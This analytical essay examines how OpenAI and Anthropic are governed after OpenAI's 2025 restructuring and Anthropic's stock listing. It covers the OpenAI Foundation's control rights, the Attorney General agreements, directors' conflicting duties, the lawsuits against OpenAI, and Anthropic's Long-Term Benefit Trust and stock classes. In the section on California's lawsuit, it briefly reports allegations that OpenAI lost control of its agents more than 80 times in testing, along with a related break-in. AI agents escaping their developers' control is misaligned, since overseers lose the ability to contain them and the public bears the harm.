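Critics objected that the nonprofit had given up its most valuable asset. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. In the illustrative table, $540 billion moves from the nonprofit to investors if OpenAI's total value reaches $1 trillion. OpenAI created the cap in case it became that valuable, and in 2019 it told the public that most of the value would go to everyone.

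The loss is less obvious if nobody knows how successful OpenAI will be. Suppose it will be worth either $100 billion or $1 trillion in total. With the numbers in the table, the capped arrangement is worth more to the nonprofit on average if the chance of $1 trillion is above about 5%. Most people who invest in OpenAI at today's prices must think the chance is much higher. With a combined ceiling of several hundred billion dollars, however, that chance would have to be far above 5% for the capped arrangement to be worth more, and the nonprofit might sensibly prefer the stake.

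Not For Private Gain took a similar view. It said it would be pleased if the nonprofit's 26%, together with a right to extra shares if OpenAI grows at least tenfold, came close to the expected value of what the nonprofit had before. Otherwise, it wrote, the deal was "a loss for the public". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of the nonprofit's new holdings at the end of 2025. The value of what it had before depends on every investor's cap and how fast that cap was rising, which OpenAI has never published. The caps no longer limit anyone's returns, so OpenAI has little commercial reason to keep them secret, and the Attorneys General could still ask it to release them.

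## Nonprofit control of OpenAI since 2025

The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns but left the OpenAI Foundation with the right to choose OpenAI Group's directors. Investors can't vote out the Foundation's own directors, who exercise this right, so its value to the public depends on what legal duties they have and who can sue them for neglecting those duties.

### Loyalty to a mission

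A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe the usual duties of care and loyalty to the organisation and its mission. If a Foundation director rejects a profitable deal because it would make AI more dangerous, she doesn't have to argue that the refusal will eventually benefit shareholders. If she approves the deal only for the money, she has probably breached her duty of loyalty. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI says that the Foundation's directors also owe duties to its "public beneficiaries".

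Those beneficiaries normally can't sue. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and a charity couldn't function if eight billion people could each challenge its decisions in court. American states therefore have their attorneys general represent a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". She has this role because OpenAI incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, shares it because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in California. One of the nonprofit's directors can usually sue as well, and a donor sometimes can if the gift came with conditions.

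An attorney general can issue subpoenas and has no financial stake in the company. But attorneys general are also politicians who supervise thousands of charities and care about local jobs. Bonta's memorandum begins by noting that OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year, and its first term keeps both headquarters in the state. He clearly had other concerns besides humanity's safety, though this doesn't show that he went easy on the company.

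*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promising to benefit humanity. Only OpenAI is controlled by a charity, so charity regulators can ask whether it has kept that promise but cannot do the same for the other two.

### The Foundation's stake and its Class N shares

The Foundation's financial stake in OpenAI Group is held through different securities from those that give it control. Its common stock amounted to about 26% of the company at the restructuring and was then worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, assuming the number of shares stayed the same.

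The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. They give it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and a right to remove them. In their commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. This lets the charity sell its stake to pay for grants without giving up oversight.

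Selling its shares would weaken the Foundation's position a little, though. Two-thirds of OpenAI Group's shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board's directors in any twelve months. If each common share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the shareholders who want it need about nine in ten of the remaining votes. If the Foundation had sold its whole stake, they would need only two in three. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use this power against directors who seem too attached to the mission. But the investors could not choose the replacements, because only the Foundation can appoint directors.

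OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the mission in its charter
- selling the company or a material part of its assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

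Most of these protect the Foundation's control rather than any particular use of it. The list leaves out the budget, lobbying, the choice of chief executive, and the large computing contracts that can make a later delay unaffordable. If the Foundation objected to such a contract, it would have to persuade OpenAI Group's directors or replace them.

The memorandum also lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N shares, so the directors could choose to end its control.

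### What the nonprofit kept and lost

Before 2025, the nonprofit's mission came before profit in every decision. Now it does so only in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI Group's directors may balance the mission against investors' interests when they set prices, choose products or decide which laws to lobby for. Not For Private Gain criticized the omission of lobbying in particular, with reason, because investors' interests can still influence the company's position on safety legislation.

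The nonprofit also lost its special authority over artificial general intelligence (AGI), including the freedom to decide not to sell it.

OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. This promise survives in a weaker form. The Attorneys General required OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as its principles, but OpenAI did not put the promise in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain thinks was necessary to make it legally binding.

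The nonprofit still has much more control than OpenAI first proposed. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, it would have held an ordinary minority stake and funded work in health care, education and science, without running the company. OpenAI dropped this plan in May 2025 after pressure from Jennings and Bonta.

### The Attorney General agreements

Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. A year later she and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, in return for 20 commitments from OpenAI.

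The most important commitment is that OpenAI Group's directors and the members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must consider only the mission, and not investors' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh investors' financial interests against public safety, so this rule is an improvement. But it is hard to enforce, because directors choose which reasons to record in the minutes of their meetings.

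Other terms are meant to make the Foundation's board more independent. At least two of its directors, including the chair of the SSC, must stay off OpenAI Group's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties attached to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, so an employee of the company helps teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee it.

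Most of the remaining terms are about sharing information. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year.

The Foundation must also give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not start until he has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

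Bonta has no veto over these changes. If he objects and the Foundation won't listen, he has to ask the San Francisco Superior Court to intervene. Three weeks' notice gives him very little time to prepare such a case, given that Jennings took more than a year to review the restructuring itself. The notice is still useful because it prevents OpenAI from presenting him with a completed change. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and Bonta reserved his right to act if OpenAI had given him false information.

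### One release and two boards

An example shows the difficulties of sitting on both boards. Suppose OpenAI Group has a new model ready, and releasing it now instead of testing it for three more months would raise the company's value by an extra $20 billion. The safety team thinks an immediate release carries a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would cost the public $1 trillion, and that three months of work would cut the chance to 0.2%. Waiting would therefore prevent $8 billion in expected harm, but the public would lose perhaps $3 billion in benefits by getting the model later.

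| What the director counts | In favour of releasing now | In favour of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on the public only | $3 billion | $8 billion | Wait |
| The public, plus the Foundation's 26% of the gain | $8.2 billion | $8 billion | Release, narrowly |
| The public, plus all shareholders' gain | $23 billion | $8 billion | Release |

A director of an ordinary company could choose the last row and approve the release. Under the Attorney General agreements, a director of OpenAI Group must use the first row because the decision concerns safety. Her duty as a Foundation director also points to waiting, so on paper her two roles do not conflict.

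The middle row is more tempting, because the Foundation would gain $5.2 billion from an immediate release and could spend it on curing diseases. As a director of OpenAI Group, she should ignore that money, because the Foundation is one of the stockholders whose financial interests she can't consider. As a Foundation director, she owes loyalty to the mission, and she might sincerely believe that $5.2 billion in grants would serve it. Not For Private Gain raises the same concern about the warrant, which could make the Foundation favour speed when the public needs caution. Selling its stake would remove most of the Foundation's financial reason to hurry, and it would still keep its Class N shares.

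A director must also recognise when a decision is about safety. If managers tell her that the model has passed its tests and ask only which month to launch it, she may treat the launch as a commercial question and consider investors' gains. Bracy notes that the company's articles do not define "safety and security". The people who prepare the board's papers can therefore influence which rule applies.

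If OpenAI Group's board approves the release and the SSC doesn't stop it, the Foundation's board could respond by removing some of the company's directors. If all eleven Foundation directors vote, a majority is six, but only two of the eleven have no seat on OpenAI Group's board. At least four directors who sit on both boards would therefore have to vote to remove colleagues, or themselves, over a decision in which they took part. They might do this after a disaster, but probably not over a risk that hasn't yet caused harm.

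One advantage of overlapping membership is that directors who sit on both boards know the business. A completely separate Foundation board would depend even more on summaries from managers. But Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who serve only the Foundation, are observers on OpenAI Group's board, so they can get its information without taking on its duties to investors. The Foundation could give most of its directors the same role.

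### The first year under the agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked all 20 commitments against public information. It rated five as met, presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, and called three "potentially noncompliant". It judged OpenAI partly compliant on protecting teenagers and left the remaining three undecided. The table shows the commitments that matter most for the Foundation's control and includes Christiano's later appointment.

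| Commitment | Record by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | In the company's charter; potentially noncompliant in practice |
| Second director who serves only the Foundation | Christiano, appointed on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline |
| Majority of independent directors at OpenAI Group | Potentially noncompliant because of directors' business ties |
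| Three committees made up of independent directors | No public confirmation that they exist |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation, free of charge | Potentially noncompliant; agreement not public |
| Annual public report on the mission | None published by September |
| Regular meetings with the Attorney General | Presumed; nothing public about them |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | No known event that required it |
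| Annual training for directors on both boards | Presumed; no public confirmation |

These ratings come from a group that opposed the restructuring, and "potentially noncompliant" often means that the group couldn't tell whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI could settle several of the questions by publishing a list of committee members or the agreement on resources.

*OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of OpenAI, concluded in October that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That seems a fair description of the board. In January 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also served the company, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In July, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, although it could have put one of them on the Foundation's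 board alone. Christiano's appointment brought the number of directors who serve only the Foundation to two out of eleven, exactly the number the agreements require.

The critics' complaints about outside interests vary in strength. Vélez and Vince run companies that are customers of OpenAI, which could make them friendlier to its management, but neither man makes money from his company's payments for ChatGPT. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, heads Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. OpenAI's deal with the chip maker Cerebras is more worrying. About two months after the restructuring agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold shares. OpenAI may have had good reasons to buy the chips, but the public cannot check who took part in the decision because the company has not disclosed the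 details of its policy on conflicts of interest.

*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dropping references to safety from its nonprofit's mission. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. Both may be right, since the alleged change happened during the restructuring, not after it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is a clearer sign of weaker commitments. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and California can penalize the company for breaking it. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, which remains in force as company policy. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally and includes safety testing by third parties, while the newer document deals mostly with models released to the public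 and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. OpenAI therefore made its weaker promises in the document that the state can most easily enforce. This looks much more like ordinary legal caution than a judgment about the mission, though directors who considered only the mission could have decided that it was the best way to comply with both sets of rules.

### The Foundation as a grantmaker

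The Foundation has also been slow to give money away. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, less than 1% of its assets, which were then worth nearly $200 billion. A private foundation, a charity that usually depends on one main source of money, must pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be nearly $10 billion.

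The payout rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. Aprill explains how it continues to qualify in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The classification also helps the Foundation keep control of the company, since tax law generally prevents a private foundation and its insiders from holding more than 20% of a business's voting stock. Campaigners who ask regulators to reclassify the Foundation so that the payout rule applies could therefore weaken its control of the company.

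Slow grantmaking is a less serious failing than weak oversight, because the Foundation can still give the money away next year but can't go back and supervise a test that has already gone wrong.

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its mission should cover both subjects. The memorandum doesn't give a date for it, but the first anniversary of the restructuring fell on 28 October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to describe how directors handle their two sets of duties, including cases where those duties conflicted, and to say whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. Giving the board its own lawyer would be a cheap and valuable reform, because the company's lawyers are poorly placed to advise the Foundation on when to overrule the company.

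### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, so the public could not read its plans for the Class N shares. Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) described the filing as preliminary. In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports that the listing would take place in 2027 or sooner.

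Several of the agreements' terms could apply to a listing. If new shares carried a vote on directors, the Foundation might have to approve them. Bonta would get 21 days' notice of any change to the company's charter that materially reduced the Class N rights. Buyers may well push for such changes, because the body that controls the company can lawfully put the mission ahead of their financial interests.

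Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses these risks in full. They say OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. Their request for disclosure is reasonable, but investors who better understand what the two describe as a governance risk could work harder to get rid of it, and it is the public's main protection.

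### Investigations by other states

State officials outside California and Delaware have also examined OpenAI, mostly as a seller of consumer products. In June 2026, days after the company's IPO filing, news broke that 42 attorneys general were jointly investigating it. New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and elderly people, and internal policies (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously.

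On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them. Florida had already sued in June. It isn't clear whether the eight suits resulted from the joint investigation, and far fewer states have sued than joined it.

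Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported that the states rely on consumer protection laws. Lawsuits under these laws can lead to fines and changes to ChatGPT, but the laws don't give Iowa or Kansas any say over who sits on the Foundation's board or whether its directors have been loyal to the mission.

### What the Musk verdict decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and donated to it, sued the organisation and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose for commercial gain, particularly through the partnership with Microsoft. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he sought $150 billion. OpenAI answered that a traditional nonprofit could never have raised enough money for advanced AI, and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was still involved.

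David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, had run one with more than a thousand employees. He told the jury how nonprofit boards customarily deal with affiliates, choose independent directors and supervise a chief executive. One such custom is that a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. Piedmont Exedra reported him as saying that, if the facts Musk's lawyers gave him were true, OpenAI had departed from custom in several important areas, though such a departure is not necessarily a breach of duty.

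Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not pursue for lack of money. The question was clever but did not address the main issue of whether the nonprofit controlled the company it was supposed to oversee.

On 18 May 2026, the nine-member jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI after the legal deadline, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the nonprofit had received a fair price from Microsoft, so the verdict does not prove that OpenAI kept its promises.

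To win the appeal he has promised, Musk would first have to overturn the finding on the deadline, and appeals courts are reluctant to reject a jury's factual findings. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had broken its mission.

### Why donors make poor enforcers

Time limits on lawsuits make it hard to enforce a charitable mission, because organisations tend to abandon a mission gradually. OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, took $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and restructured in 2025. The jury found that 2024 was too late to sue, but a donor who had sued in 2019 would have struggled to show that anything had gone wrong, since the nonprofit was still in charge and had good reasons for raising money.

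Attorneys general have more time to sue, and California law gives its Attorney General ten years to do so over the misuse of charitable assets. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's case in 2025. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, which made it easy to suspect that he wanted to damage OpenAI more than protect its mission. Even if he was sincere, the public should not have to rely on a billionaire competitor to defend its interest in a charity.

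The suit was much more useful as a source of information. Altman, Mira Murati and several former directors testified under oath, and Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested two delays. Without the suit, outsiders would know very little about how the nonprofit has used its powers. Bonta and Jennings could have asked the same questions in private, but they might not have published the answers.

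### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards while assuring the public that it had them. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

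The complaint also suggests that the agreements had not given Bonta the information he wanted. The memorandum entitled him to quarterly meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. But he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, including by publishing technical and independent reports. OpenAI did publish more about this incident than companies usually do about their failures, but Bonta's complaint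 is largely about the incidents it has not described.

The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its charity law. This makes the case easier to prove, because Bonta can focus on what OpenAI did and told the public without having to show what its directors were thinking. But it also makes the case less useful as a test of the agreements. In a suit for breach of charitable duty, a court could examine whether the Foundation's directors had supervised the company at all, and could replace them if they had not. Bonta may still bring such a suit, since the memorandum preserves his rights.

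He wants the court to impose penalties, take away profits from the risky practices and order OpenAI to change those practices. Penalties on the Foundation would be a strange remedy, because they would come out of money the charity is supposed to spend for the public. The public would benefit more from an order requiring the Foundation to hire its own safety staff and report their findings to the court.

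## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

No charity controls Anthropic, so its public purpose depends on its legal form as a public benefit corporation (PBC) and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which chooses most of its directors.

### The balancing duty

Delaware has allowed companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. A PBC's charter names a public benefit, which for Anthropic is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company's conduct affects.

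If Anthropic's directors learned that delaying a model by two months would cost shareholders $3 billion but spare the public an estimated $10 billion in harm, they could delay it without having to argue that shareholders would eventually gain. They could also release it without delay. A court will accept either decision if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This test is similar to the business judgment rule, and a board with competent lawyers will rarely fail it. OpenAI Group's directors have less freedom on safety and security, but only because of the Attorney General agreements.

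Being a PBC can matter a great deal when a bidder offers shareholders a very high price. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, he said, they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a PBC could have considered who the buyer was. Directors of an AI company that is a PBC could use that freedom to keep a powerful model away from a reckless bidder.

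Under Delaware law, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. Without this rule, hardly any founder could vote on such decisions, but it lets people with billions of dollars at stake help decide how much profit to give up. Two of Anthropic's co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are directors. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the price in November's stock market listing, each stake is worth about $20 billion.

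### Reports and the right to sue

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. Unless its charter requires more, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or have a third party check it.

Anthropic does more than this minimum. It has promised to publish its Public Benefit Report every year, and the 2026 edition ends with a commentary from the trust. The company assesses itself against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and strengthening democracy. It would be hard to show that Anthropic had failed at these in any given year, because so much depends on other people. The longest time that a serious safety alert went unanswered would be a much more useful measure. Sarah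 Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really do think their work is good for humanity, which is a reason to want measures the company didn't choose.

Only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance these interests. At a private company, they must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. At a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI Group is still private, and 2% of it was worth about $17 billion at its June 2026 valuation, so only a few holders could sue, including Microsoft and the Foundation. Anthropic's listing lowered its threshold to $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each, which any sizeable pension fund could buy.

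Making it easier for shareholders to sue may not help the public much. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety has the same right to sue as one who thinks it spends too little, and investors are more likely to have the first complaint. A successful shareholder could usually expect a court order but no money. This is because charters usually excuse directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith, and Delaware law counts a failure to balance competing interests as neither for this purpose, unless the charter says otherwise. Users and bystanders can't sue over the balance because the balancing requirement doesn't give directors a duty to them. PBC law therefore gives directors who want to put the public first a good defence, but it puts little pressure on those who don't.

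### How xAI left the form

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The public did not learn of the change until CNBC reported it in August 2025. No regulator had to approve it, and Musk controlled the company, so nobody else could stop it.

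Delaware has also made it easier for a PBC to become an ordinary company. This once required the votes of two-thirds of its shares, but since 2020 the board's approval and a simple majority have been enough unless the charter requires more. Ordinary companies also become PBCs. Ortutay notes that the software developer Veeva Systems, which listed as an ordinary company in 2013, did so in 2021. Veeva, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are among the few listed PBCs, and all are far smaller than Anthropic.

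Anthropic's founders hold just over half the general votes, so they could probably win a shareholder vote to drop PBC status by themselves. They would still need the board's approval, and the trust chooses most of the board, so the security of Anthropic's PBC status depends on the trust's independence.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve an aim instead (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Stockholders are an awkward choice for this role because they are unlikely to sue trustees for giving profit too much weight.

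The trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Richard Fontaine joined. The company also picked the first five trustees, so it has had some say in the membership from the beginning, although consultation is less than a veto. One of those five was Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 for a government post and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

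The trustees exercise their power through Class T stock, which elects directors but carries no claim on profits. In 2023 it let them elect one of the board's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presented this as a way to fit the company's governance to the unusual risks and opportunities of transformative AI. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

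The trustees must also receive advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to the directors they chose, but they can't block the action themselves. They also have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they think a model is dangerous, they can advise the board, and if the board ignores them, they can replace those directors.

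For three years Anthropic asked the public to trust this arrangement without publishing the trust agreement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreement appeared in October 2026 among the exhibits to the company's prospectus. Anthropic had little excuse for the delay, because nothing in a document about who may dismiss trustees would have helped a competitor.

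### Five classes of stock

Anthropic describes its own structure as "novel" on the front of the prospectus, which sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
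| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Class F stock does the most to keep outside investors from gaining control, because issuing more stock can't dilute its 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg calculates that the co-founders could give away 98% of their own shares and keep this control. They have pledged to give away 80%. According to the prospectus, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

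The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not in the group. A majority of the members decides how to vote the share, so four people can win any general vote even if every other shareholder opposes them. If the members can't form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

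The founders' 50.1% share of the votes disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. If four left and three stayed, two people could cast that entire share, even though the provision is meant to preserve the judgment of a group. Class T doesn't expire this way, so the trust would become much stronger after the founders had gone. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

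Anthropic's public offering has closed. The company set the price on 18 November, when the Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The banks then exercised their option to buy extra shares, bringing the final total to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The main governance terms from October appear to have remained in place. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the same division of power on the first day of trading.

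### Seven seats and a missing director

Four of Anthropic's seven board seats belonged to the trust in October 2026, but one of them was empty.

| Seats | Directors on 7 October 2026 | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them under the prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan; one vacancy | The trust | The trust |
| 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | All general votes, with 50.1% held by the founders' company |
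| 1 | Yasmin Razavi | Voting preferred shareholders | All general votes, with 50.1% held by the founders' company |

The founders' gains from the listing came mainly from earlier investors, who lost their separate right to elect a director. The trust kept its four seats.

The vacancy left the board with six directors, three of them chosen by the trust, so the trust's choices could not outvote the others. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so his side would have won an evenly split vote on an ordinary question such as a release date. The seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, who then ran the software company Confluent, resigned in May. Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined only in April. Directors chosen by the trust therefore outnumbered the others for only a few weeks between the spring and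 early October 2026.

If the trust fills the seat, its four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive by four votes to three. He would remain a director, because only the general shareholders can remove him from the board, and the founders' company controls those shareholders' votes. The founders could not vote out the four directors, because that power belongs to the trust. They could threaten to leave and take employees with them, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, or try to change the trust itself.

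If the seat were still empty, the dismissal would probably fail because three votes out of six are not a majority, even though, as loops notes, the chief executive can't break a tie in which he has a conflict of interest.

In a dispute over a dangerous model, the founders and other managers can go ahead unless a majority of directors stops them. The trust therefore needs four directors who know about the problem, agree that it is serious and are willing to act together. The trustees have to choose these directors well before the dispute begins, because they have no role in management and may hear about the model too late to find replacements.

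### Who can override the trust

From the start, Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe" for an experimental arrangement and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

The exact thresholds are harder to establish. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its facts, gives 85% of voting power from November 2025. For the period before that, it lists two routes, one requiring 75% and the other depending on separate majorities of founders' and preferred stock. These figures fit Anthropic's promise of a rising threshold, but they predate the charter the company adopted in September 2026. loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust in that charter and concluded that any such power must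 lie in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

The prospectus has changed who can use the override. If the founders and employees can now do so together, as Mowshowitz concludes without giving a percentage, the employees' Class E stock matters much more than its limited votes suggest. Rijo reports that employees lose this stock if they join a competitor, so those who do cannot take part in an override. Many employees care a great deal about safety, but they also work for the founders and own shares that would fall in value if the trust halted a major product.

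If Anthropic had applied even the old 85% rule to general votes after the listing, the founders would now have a veto over any attempt to use the failsafe, because they hold 50.1% of the votes. With the founders' support, outside investors would still need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach 85%.

### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and the researcher Idan Reiter think investors are right to want such an override. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can override investors to serve a cause and who choose their own successors. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't replace them, and nobody can tie their pay to a goal as vague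 as benefiting humanity, so little stops them from making a serious mistake. In the worst outcome, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians hurt investors and also set back their own cause.

The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to give the subsidiary a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. The independent directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

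In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever fought each other in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

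In 2022 Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's directors and gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had wanted to end those sales but no longer had any way to do so. Unilever separated its ice cream business into another company in 2025, and Fried and Reiter say one effect was that the board could never again cause Unilever such trouble.

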